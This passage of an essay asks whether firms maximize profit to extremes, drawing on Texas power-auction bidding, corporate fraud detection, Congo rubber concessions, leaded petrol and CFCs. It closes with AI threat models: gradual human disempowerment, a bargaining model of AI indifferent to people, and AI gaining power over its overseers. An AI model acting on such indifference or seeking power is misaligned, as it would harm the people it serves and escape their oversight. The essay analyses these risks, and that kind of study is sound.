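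The evidence on incentives is harder to interpret. In *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Andrew Belnap, Kaitlyn Kroeger and Jacob Thornock compared 31 proposed explanations for differences in companies' tax rates. A company's investments, such as research that earns tax credits, accounted for 34% of the variation in the rates companies paid in cash, and financial pressure for 21%. The structure of chief executives' pay explained relatively little, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that managers pass up tax savings because they aren't rewarded for finding them. Yet the identity of the manager accounted for 24%, and executives took their approach to tax with them when they changed companies. These differences between managers could reflect skill, conscience or tolerance for risk.

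### An auction with a known best answer

Nobody can calculate the lowest tax bill that each company could have arranged. In the Texas electricity market, economists could calculate the best bid.

Texas opened the electricity market in 2001. Generating firms sell most of their power through private contracts and schedule their output a day ahead. If the next evening turns out hotter or cooler than expected, the grid operator uses an hourly auction to buy extra power or to get firms to cut production. Only 2–5% of electricity goes through this auction. Each firm states how much it will supply at each price, in up to 40 steps, and all firms get the price at which supply meets demand.

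Outsiders can estimate a power plant's costs because they can find out how efficiently it turns fuel into electricity and what the fuel costs. In most industries, researchers can't tell whether a high price reflects high costs or a firm exploiting its customers. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used the power plant information to work out what each firm should have bid to maximize its profit. They subtracted rivals' offers from total demand to get the amount the firm could sell at each price, then found the price that earned it the most. Repeating this for different levels of demand gave the firm's most profitable bid schedule.

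Suppose that, given its rivals' offers, a firm can sell 600 − 10*p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to produce. Its best price is $40, at which it sells 200 units and makes $4,000. If it has already promised 100 units to a customer at a fixed price, a higher market price earns it nothing extra on those units, and its best price falls to $35. Firms kept these contracts secret, so Hortaçsu and Puller inferred them from the firms' bids. A firm gains from a higher price when it is selling more than it has promised and from a lower price when it is selling less, so the size of its contracts should be the quantity at which its bid equals its cost.

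They then compared each firm's actual profit with the most it could have earned, counting only profit beyond what it would have made by staying out of the auction. A firm that stayed out would score 0% and a perfect bidder 100%. These are some of the results for early weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003.

| Firm | Best possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved |
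|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| City of San Antonio | $1,241 | $290 | 23% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |

Reliant was an outlier. Of the 35 firms, 22 achieved less than 20%, and two would have done better by staying out of the auction. Most of the firms that did badly had priced themselves out of it. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe would not add power until the price reached $33 or cut output until it fell to $11, although it had a plant that could do either at a cost of $28.

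Fear of regulators doesn't seem to explain these mistakes. A firm afraid of being accused of overcharging would have bid close to its costs, but these firms bid too far from them. The owners' aims don't explain much either. After Hortaçsu and Puller controlled for size and technology, city-owned utilities did about as well as investor-owned ones.

The firms also had enough information to bid better. The grid operator published everyone's combined bids after two days. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a crude rule under which a firm made the best response to its rivals' bids from three days earlier, as if they would bid the same way again. The rule would have earned the average firm $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bidding, and it significantly outperformed the actual bids of every firm except Reliant. Hortaçsu and Puller thought it would be simple to program as an add-in to the firms'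 trading software.

### Firms that had not looked

Hortaçsu and Puller suggested that the small firms might have been right not to bother. Someone in the market told them that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run.

The potential profits look large enough to justify that, though. Guadalupe missed out on $2,240 in the hour studied. Over 250 weekdays, that one hour would add up to $560,000, more than half the yearly running cost. Hortaçsu and colleagues later extrapolated to the whole year and estimated that the best bids would earn firms between $4.3 million and $37.4 million more than staying out. These figures may be too high, because an early evening hour is probably more profitable than most, but even a quarter of $4.3 million would roughly cover the running cost.

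The small firms look more like Simon's satisficers than like maximizers who had decided that better bidding wasn't worth the cost. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done, and that they found the researchers' analysis useful. They could hardly have weighed the cost of a trading desk against profits they had never measured. Most of their income came from private contracts, so the auction may have seemed too minor to think about.

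Firms did not improve much with experience. Hortaçsu and Puller found that firms closed the gap by about 10 percentage points a year, and Hortaçsu and colleagues found almost no further learning in the market's second year. Competition didn't remove the weak bidders either, at least not quickly, since only one of the firms they analysed had changed hands by 2005.

The later study tried to measure how strategically each firm was thinking. It used a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model in which players at level 0 don't think strategically, players at level 1 assume that everyone else is at level 0, and players at higher levels assume that everyone else is at a lower level than they are. In Texas, a level-0 firm offered only what its contracts required. The best predictor of a firm's level was its size, followed by its traders' education. Firms tended to be at a higher level if their traders had a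 degree in economics, business or finance, or had attended a leading research university. Hortaçsu and colleagues contrast a large company, whose trader had spent years trading energy, with a small one, whose trader had spent two years on a trading desk and more than 20 operating power systems.

The economist Ariel Pakes, who discussed an early version of the study at a conference, pointed out that it had to rely on detailed, untested assumptions, though he still thought that researchers had to start somewhere (Pakes (2017), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*). One of the study's results depends much less on those assumptions. In October 2002 a large nuclear generator shut down for about two months, which made it more profitable for other firms to hold out for higher prices. The three largest firms in the study changed their bids accordingly. The three smallest adjusted to changes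 in their own costs but didn't react to the shutdown.

The two studies are good evidence for limited search, because the gap was smaller at firms with more skill and resources. They are weaker evidence that giving a firm better analysts would close the gap, because they compared different firms and did not test what happens when a firm like Guadalupe gains a trading floor. Size does not fully explain the gap either, since TXU owned more generating capacity than Reliant but achieved half as large a share of its potential profit.

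### When weak bidding is the problem

In the argument about edge instantiation, stronger optimization is what does the damage. In Texas, much of the damage came from firms that optimized badly. When a firm with a cheap plant priced itself out, the grid operator had to call on a more expensive one. In the hours for which Hortaçsu and Puller had complete data, production in the auction cost 27% more than it needed to. The six most successful bidders, by exploiting their power over prices, caused only 19% of that waste. The other firms caused 81%. (Complete data existed for just 62 of 220 periods, mostly in the market's first six months.)

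Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the six smallest firms in their model bidding as skillfully as a medium-sized one. Production costs fell by about 7% when the grid needed extra power and by 18% when it needed less. Costs also fell if the largest firm took over the smallest firm's bidding, but they rose by at least 18% if the two largest firms merged their bidding. In these simulations, the public benefited from more skillful bidding but was harmed when firms gained more control over the market.

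This is roughly what we would expect from Goldilocks' Law in a reasonably well-designed market. The auction rewards low-cost firms for offering their power, so a firm that pursues profit more competently usually lowers the cost of producing electricity. The same competence would do harm if emitting an unregulated waste product were the most profitable option.

### What better search would add

If limited search is the main thing that keeps firms from maximizing profit, an optimizer with far better search should come much closer to the maximum. In the Texas auction, though, even a perfect bidder in Reliant's place would have made only about 27% more, and would still have been submitting just a list of electricity prices. The crude rule with three-day-old data would have captured nearly all of that gain.

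The ceiling is low because Hortaçsu and Puller, who wanted to know how well firms bid, rightly took the plants, contracts, auction rules and rivals' bids as given. Their 100% is therefore the most a firm could earn by changing only its own bids. A firm could also collude with its rivals, sabotage a competitor's plant or persuade the state to rewrite the auction rules. The extremity claim is about this wider set of options, and nobody has calculated which of them is most profitable. An optimizer that had already perfected its bids could gain more only by changing something else, so being close to the maximum in one market might make it more likely to try something extreme elsewhere. Whether it did would depend on deterrence and on its other goals.

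A firm's profit is also a poor measure of how closely its actions resemble the best ones. The supermarket chain in the example earned almost 99% of the maximum with prices that were noticeably wrong. The agent with the cauldron was already 99.9% certain to succeed when it built the extra helpers to gain the last fraction of a percent. A firm might come across a plan like that if it pursues the last 1% of profit, but it may never do so if it stops at 99%.

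The extremity claim therefore describes firms poorly. Firms pass up profit even when it is legal, easy to find and worth millions. But the clearest measurements suggest that they do so because their search is limited, and search is getting cheaper. The small generators in Texas lacked somebody with the time and training to download public data and run a fairly simple calculation, which an AI agent can now do for much less than a trading floor costs. If firms like Guadalupe adopt such tools and their bids improve, that will support the view that only limited search held them back. If they have the tools and still bid badly, Cyert and March's account of the firm as a coalition with several goals and slack will look like the better explanation.

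## What restrains institutions, and what happened where restraint was weak

Nobody was stopping the small Texas generators from bidding better, but other firms know how they could make more money and hold back because of how others might respond. The main restraints are specific rules, broader legal standards, punishment of individual managers, outsiders who can compete or use force, and staff who refuse an order or report it. Most of these work only if somebody finds out what the firm is doing.

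### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour. They leave a court to decide afterwards what a standard requires, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Writing a precise rule takes more work than writing a standard, but the government does that work only once, whereas everyone who follows or applies a standard has to figure out what it means. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

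Loopholes complicate this comparison. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argued that a simple tax rule will give the wrong answer for some unusual transactions. This would matter little if those transactions stayed rare, but advisers sell them to clients until they are common. Lawmakers then add exceptions, which can be exploited in turn. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah, who wants Congress to adopt a general anti-abuse rule, says the American tax code now has more than a million words and the regulations add over four million.

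A general anti-avoidance rule is, despite its name, a standard. It lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of a transaction that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. A firm can't easily plan to only just comply if it doesn't know where a judge will set the limit.

In the example with two kinds of waste, the ban on waste A failed because switching to waste B cost the firm 200 less than cleaning up. Suppose the law instead makes firms pay for any unreasonable harm downstream, here 500. If a court would hold the firm liable with probability *q*, switching costs it an extra 500*q* on average, so cleaning up is the better choice whenever *q* is above 0.4. The law can still work if lawmakers have never heard of waste B and the court gets more than half of such cases wrong.

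The same uncertainty also deters useful changes. If the firm found a harmless process that saved 200, but feared a 50% chance that a confused court would make it pay 500, it would keep its old process. In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Choi (2019) describes similar confusion in American tax cases. Judges have traditionally applied anti-abuse tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer but not the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so the results are inconsistent.

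How well standards work also depends heavily on who applies them. Levmore, in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, points out that anti-abuse rules work only in the government's favor. That makes them hard to exploit but requires some trust in the government. They can also fail if judges read them narrowly. Loutinsky (2021), in *Gladwellian Taxation*, notes that legislatures often have to rewrite general anti-avoidance rules, and describes four versions of Canada's. So a standard does not end the contest Kane described between regulators and firms, though it probably means fewer rounds.

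### Managers, rivals and staff

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, who may have known nothing about the offence. A manager who owns little of the company may gain from breaking the law even when the company loses. Personal liability is meant to fix this by making the manager pay or go to prison.

Insurance weakens the restraint that lawsuits place on managers. Large American companies usually insure their directors and officers against lawsuits, but the insurance does not cover them if a court finds that they committed fraud, so they have a strong reason to settle before a verdict. When they settle, the insurer pays much of the money shareholders receive, and nobody establishes whether the managers meant to deceive anyone.

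Rivals, customers and governments can restrain a firm without proving that any particular manager did wrong. A rival can sell a safer product, customers can stop buying, and a government can close a factory. But customers have to notice the harm, and a government has to be willing to stop it.

Staff usually notice problems first, because they see the plans before anyone else. If managers overrule them, as Volkswagen's managers did, staff can still go to a journalist or regulator. There is good evidence on how often this happens.

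### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American companies between 1996 and 2004. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that came to light, along with many frivolous claims. The researchers kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed dismissed cases and very small settlements, which left 216 cases. All were alleged frauds, since none reached a verdict. For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

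| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, account for much of the rest. Auditors and the SEC, the American financial markets regulator, were supposed to catch fraud, but together they found only about a sixth of the cases. The public often credits the wrong person. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but by this method the credit goes to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

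Dyck and colleagues think employees are good at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their work, whereas a regulator has to search for it. But reporting it often hurts an employee's career. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who kept quiet.

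Money encourages employees to report fraud. A person who reports a company for defrauding the American government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. These rewards are more often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues detected no effect from a new legal protection for whistleblowers that Congress passed after the Enron scandal.

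All of this concerns frauds that somebody exposed. We would also need to know how many frauds were never exposed to judge how well these restraints work.

### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

The fall of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, provided an unusual way to find out. Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large public companies in 2001. When its reputation collapsed along with Enron, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists, analysts and short sellers were also looking for the next Enron among Andersen's former clients.

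Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. The share of firms that commit fraud equals the share that commit fraud and get caught, divided by the chance that a fraudulent firm gets caught:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught | fraud)

Outsiders can usually observe only the top of this fraction. To estimate the bottom, Dyck and colleagues assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other firms before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud among them. Under these assumptions, if frauds came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other firms, the true rate at the other firms would also be 3%, and the normal chance of detection would be one third.

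Those round numbers are invented, but one third was their best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting one. The one-third estimate implies that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

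Despite what happened at Enron, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other firms in the preceding years on eight measures of actual or likely fraud, which supports the assumption that they were equally honest. The assumption that the new auditors caught every fraud is surely false, but if they missed some, the normal chance of detection is even lower than one third and fraud is more common than estimated.

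These figures weaken the case for relying on detection, but they are also some evidence against the extremity claim. About 90% of large companies don't commit securities fraud in a given year, even though most of those that do get away with it. Fear of getting caught may still explain much of this restraint, since a one in three chance of disaster is a serious risk.

Managers commit fraud for their own benefit, and the company is usually one of the victims, so fraud should not be treated as a company's ruthless pursuit of profit. Drawing on earlier studies, Dyck and colleagues estimate that a fraud costs the company an average of 25% of its share value if it is detected and 11% if it is not, or about 16% when weighted by the chance of detection. A company that was better at maximizing its own value would probably commit less fraud.

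### Rubber quotas in the Congo Free State

American companies face all of these restraints at once, so we can't tell from their good behaviour what would happen if the restraints were removed. The rubber companies of the Congo Free State faced hardly any of these restraints.

King Leopold II of Belgium obtained the Congo as his personal colony in 1885 after promising other European powers that he would end the slave trade and allow free trade. Running the colony was expensive, and in 1891 and 1892 he declared all its land and raw materials the property of his state and began granting large areas to private companies. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), studied the two largest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise. Rubber grew wild in their forests, and the invention of the pneumatic tyre had just created enormous demand for it.

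The companies had a monopoly, their own militias, the support of the colonial army and official permission to use force. Leopold, the ruler who should have restrained them, was the majority owner of both and so profited from their success. The companies' European agents earned more when their posts produced more rubber. An agent counted the men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, typically about four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. As the nearby vines gave out, men in one area had to spend about ten of every 14 days in the forest.

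Armed sentries enforced the quotas. They took families hostage, and they whipped and killed people. Around one post, they imprisoned 44 village chiefs in a single month. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to use violence against the villagers. Employees can restrain an institution only if they object to what it does, and these companies chose sentries who would not object to the violence.

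Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for each bullet they used, as proof that they had not wasted it. The hands were themselves a proxy, and the historian Adam Hochschild reports in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that some soldiers who had used a bullet for hunting cut a hand off a living person to account for it.

Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero give the best-known estimate of ten million, about half the population, between 1880 and 1920. That figure covers the whole Congo and a period much longer than the 14 years of the two concessions. There was no proper census until the 1920s, so any estimate depends on a guess about the starting population. Other estimates are several times lower, but even those would make this one of the worst crimes of the colonial period. Many of the deaths came from famine and disease, especially sleeping sickness, though forced labour made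 both worse by keeping people away from their fields.

The effects have lasted more than a century. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old concessions with people living just outside. Leopold's officials had drawn the borders along river basins before they knew much about the interior, so the two sides should otherwise have been similar. People inside now have significantly less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, probably because the companies replaced chiefs who resisted with men who would enforce the quotas.

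The companies left in 1906. By then they had nearly exhausted the wild rubber, and reports of the atrocities, including those of the British consul Roger Casement, had caused an outcry in Europe. Belgium took the colony from its king in 1908. Outsiders stronger than the companies did intervene, but only when little rubber was left. It is impossible to say how much longer the quotas would have lasted if there had been more.

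This case is the strongest support so far for the view that restraint, rather than limited search, keeps companies from doing serious harm. Within a few years of receiving their powers, ordinary commercial firms were holding families hostage to raise output, and they needed no ingenious plan to do it. But the concessions gave the firms private armies at the same time as they freed the firms from the law, so we cannot tell from this case how much was due to weak restraint and how much to greater power.

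The conduct of Abir and Anversoise is weaker evidence that companies maximize profit. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50. A firm that planned to use all that time would have protected the vines and labourers it depended on, but a company agent who wanted this year's bonus had no reason to. The Soviet whaling fleets similarly destroyed their own future catch.

### A century of leaded petrol

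In the early 1920s General Motors began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that made engines run better. People already knew that lead was poisonous. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that workers who handled the additive at a New Jersey refinery fell ill and that 80% of those affected had convulsions. Five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". He told a federal hearing that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize the condition in someone who had inhaled the additive. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, reports that nobody in power heeded either warning.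 By 1950 leaded petrol was almost universal in the United States.

Henderson had explained why two of the usual restraints, customers and governments, would fail. Customers could not see the harm, most of which fell on other people. Governments could not easily measure it, because until the 1940s no instrument could detect such small amounts of lead. When better evidence arrived, the industry disputed it. In 1974 employees of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, published an article that blamed paint for nearly all the lead in the soil around houses. Mielke then helped test garden soil across Baltimore and found that the high lead levels were concentrated in the inner city. Later work in Minnesota identified traffic as a major source of children's lead exposure.

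McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much this lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQs. They combined blood tests of young children with earlier research on how much each level of lead reduces IQ. Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points in total, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

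National blood tests began only in 1976. For earlier years, McFarland and colleagues estimated children's lead levels from leaded petrol sales, using the close relationship between the two after 1976. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, and the petrol industry was not responsible for all of the loss, but the loss was certainly very large.

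American officials proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that even some public health experts were sceptical because they feared it would divert money and attention from lead paint. Lead began to come out of petrol because it ruined catalytic converters, which new cars needed from 1975 to reduce other pollutants. Carmakers now needed unleaded petrol, whatever they thought about children's health. Minnesota later tried to ban leaded petrol, but federal law didn't allow it. The state petitioned Congress instead, and in 1986 the federal government began to reduce lead in petrol rapidly.

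The additive remained profitable elsewhere. By 2001 its only major manufacturer was a British firm, later called Innospec, and its main customers included Indonesia and Iran. Indonesia had planned to stop using leaded petrol in 2000. According to an internal company note that Peeples (2014) quoted in the Huffington Post, this "obviously did not happen", and the firm had since earned $277 million there.

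Bribery was one reason it did not happen. According to the SEC (2010), Innospec paid about $6.3 million in bribes to officials in Indonesia and Iraq, and the contracts it won in return brought profits of about $60 million. It also paid to make a competitor's product fail a field test in Iraq. The small Texas generators left easy, legal profits unclaimed, while Innospec's managers, facing the decline of their main product, sought much riskier ones. This fits Cyert and March's idea that firms search hardest when they miss their targets.

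Innospec settled with the American and British authorities for $40.2 million in 2010, of which $2.2 million was for unrelated conduct. The bribery had earned the company about $60 million, so after the remaining $38 million penalty it was still roughly $22 million ahead, before legal costs. The SEC waived most of what it could have claimed because Innospec could not afford to pay. The British judge called the British share of the fine "wholly inadequate", as The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* reported, but he did not want to bankrupt the firm and harm innocent employees.

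Personal liability did not have this limit. In 2014 a British court jailed three former executives for between 18 months and four years and gave a fourth a suspended sentence, according to Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives*. A manager who foresaw both outcomes would have had good reason to refuse, even if the company had good reason to go ahead.

Most of the remaining countries gave up leaded petrol without a court case. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) started a campaign against it, 117 countries still used it. UNEP could not force anyone to stop. It worked with governments and companies to publicize the health evidence, test people's blood, overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers, and help pay for refinery upgrades. In July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning, Algeria became the last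 country to stop, as UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) announced.

### Why the makers of CFCs supported a ban

Governments acted much faster against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and they soon strengthened it into a near-total ban.

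The CFC industry at first behaved much like the makers of leaded petrol. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science and lobbied against regulation. It also looked into substitutes, but cut back that work in the early 1980s, when new American rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the threat of regulation returned. The following year DuPont revived its research and supported international limits. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

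DuPont had sound commercial reasons for changing sides. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted the cheaper product. If the United States acted alone, European producers could keep selling CFCs and take DuPont's foreign customers. A treaty would bind DuPont's rivals too, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

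Innospec also had a lead-free alternative and might have made the same calculation. But it was the only major producer of the old additive, so a ban would not have restricted any rivals, and its alternative did less for engines. The Court of Appeal's *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014) records British prosecutors' argument that Innospec promoted alternatives only enough to avoid being "left behind" when leaded petrol finally ended. A firm's support for a ban seems to depend largely on whether it expects to sell the replacement.

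The ozone case includes the kind of substitution Yudkowsky describes. Some replacements, called HCFCs, still did some damage to the ozone layer. Others, called HFCs, did not, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce them. Some producers also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The patches still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering, because each substitute did less damage to it than the gas it replaced.

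LeCun's claim that law can align corporations fits this case better than any other here. But it also helped that the harm was visible from satellites, a few companies made most of the gas, and the largest of them could profit from obeying the law.

### Strength was not enough

In all three cases, governments had the power to stop the harm long before it ended. Belgium and Britain were far stronger than Abir. The American government could have banned leaded petrol in 1925, and Indonesia's could have in 2000. But they lacked information or a reason to act. Leopold profited from the rubber, American officials had no clear measurements, and Innospec bribed some of the Indonesians who would have made the decision.

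A stronger outsider is not always needed to stop an institution. No foreign power forced the Chinese government to end the famine of the Great Leap Forward, but the government changed course only after a large share of the victims had died. Outsiders seem to matter mostly because they can act before an institution has its own reasons to stop, and because they are less likely to share in the profits.

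These cases do not support a single explanation of why most firms are fairly tame. The Congo companies became brutal almost as soon as they could, as one would expect if restraint were the main reason. The makers of leaded petrol were also weakly restrained, and for decades they kept selling a profitable but harmful product and argued with anyone who objected. But their conduct mostly did not become more extreme until Innospec's market began to disappear.

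These disasters, like the famous loophole cases, can't show how often restraints prevent something terrible, because few people write books about firms that behaved decently despite weak restraints.

### The disaster that leaves no historians

Evidence about the very worst outcomes has a more basic limit. Every surviving society will find that no institution has destroyed humanity, however dangerous institutions are, because nobody would be left to observe it if one had.

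Imagine 2,000 copies of the Earth as it was a few centuries ago. On 1,000 of them, institutions can never destroy humanity. On each of the other 1,000, there is an even chance that an institution will have done so by now. Today about 1,500 of these planets still have people on them, and on none of those has an institution ever destroyed humanity. People on the roughly 500 surviving planets that were at risk can't tell from this fact alone that theirs is not one of the 1,000 safe ones.

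Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should take any comfort from having survived. One view is that they should take a little, because two thirds of the planets still inhabited are safe, compared with half at the start. Others reply that nobody could have observed the alternative, so survival should not change anyone's mind. Even on the first view, a risk as high as one in two leaves survivors only somewhat more confident that they live on a safe planet.

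Smaller disasters don't have this problem to the same degree. The Congo Free State left millions of survivors, and leaded petrol left hundreds of millions. Records of such harms can show how they start, how fast they grow and who manages to stop them. These records are more useful than the fact that people are still here for judging the risk of something worse.

Even these records have gaps, which tend to make institutions look better than they were. Two thirds of corporate frauds never come to light. Nobody tested a national sample of American children for lead until half a century after Henderson's warning. Before Leopold handed the Congo to Belgium, he had most of his state's archives burned.

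## Whether the same restraints would hold for AI systems

The rubber companies in the Congo had to find sentries who would carry out their orders. An institution that used AI systems instead of people might never face that restraint. Other restraints could weaken as well, if AI systems grew stronger than anyone who opposed them, acted faster than regulators, or had no career or liberty to lose in court. But some restraints may work better on AI than on people, because developers can shape an AI system's goals and test it before they use it.

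### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

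Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies supply coffee because people want it and can afford it, and most people can afford it because they have jobs. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept using people would lose ground to those that didn't. People could lose influence this way even if nobody planned a takeover and each AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Other institutions might not correct the problem. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in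 which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which people can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. They count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

The closest existing evidence comes from states that fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. These states tend to be less responsive to their citizens, but they have lost only part of their dependence on people because they still need human soldiers and officials.

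The Congo is an awkward case for the argument. Abir and Anversoise took hostages because they depended completely on the villagers' labour. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done abhorrent things while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance limits how badly institutions can treat people, because a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses.

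Mohseni's (2026) model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* helps explain the Congo case. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, and a stronger party can make failure very painful for the weaker one. A villager who brought in rubber did better than one who refused, but far worse than if the companies had never come.

The model also shows when trade alone could keep people as well off as they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. Suppose also that the AI cares nothing for people and gives them resources only in exchange for their help. If it could produce 60% as much without them, it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep their help, so a deal could suit both sides, although people might bargain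 badly and get less than a tenth. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up at most 5%, so no deal could leave people as well off as before.

People who supply nothing useful can still get their tenth if they can do enough damage. In this example, a completely independent AI would rather give people a tenth of what it could produce than lose more than that in a conflict. But the same act of sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of a more productive AI's output. Once people can neither help nor hurt the AI enough to matter, they do as well as before only if it cares about them.

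Mohseni's conclusion depends on the assumption that more capable AI will become more independent and harder to hurt. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on them. Some writers also argue that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. This argument is somewhat reassuring about deliberate attacks, but less so about competition for land and energy, where the harm comes from neglect.

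### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Only a few dozen people would control the leading companies and states. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, these leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control by competing, and so would have strong reason to agree to stop. The notes' guess is that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

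Defenders of the original argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. However, British kings lost that power partly through civil war, an execution and the threat of further revolts, which looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss.

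Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios include many ways for one problem to make another worse but hardly any for societies to notice and correct what is happening. People argue, organize and fight over new technology. The mere expectation that AI will take over could cause political upheaval before any system was able to take over.

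This objection is most convincing for the early stages. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because police officers may refuse to clear the streets. People who resisted late might have no labour or cooperation left to withhold. Resistance can also be slow even when someone sees the danger early, as Henderson did with leaded petrol.

Human staff would do little to restrain institutions even in the critics' preferred forecast, where a few dozen people keep power while machines do the work. Those people would command companies and armies that need no human agreement. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the catastrophe claim, particularly whether everyone would lose power or only nearly everyone. Both expect human employees who can refuse an order to become much less important, so much depends on whether AI employees would refuse.

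### Colleagues who copy and colleagues who object

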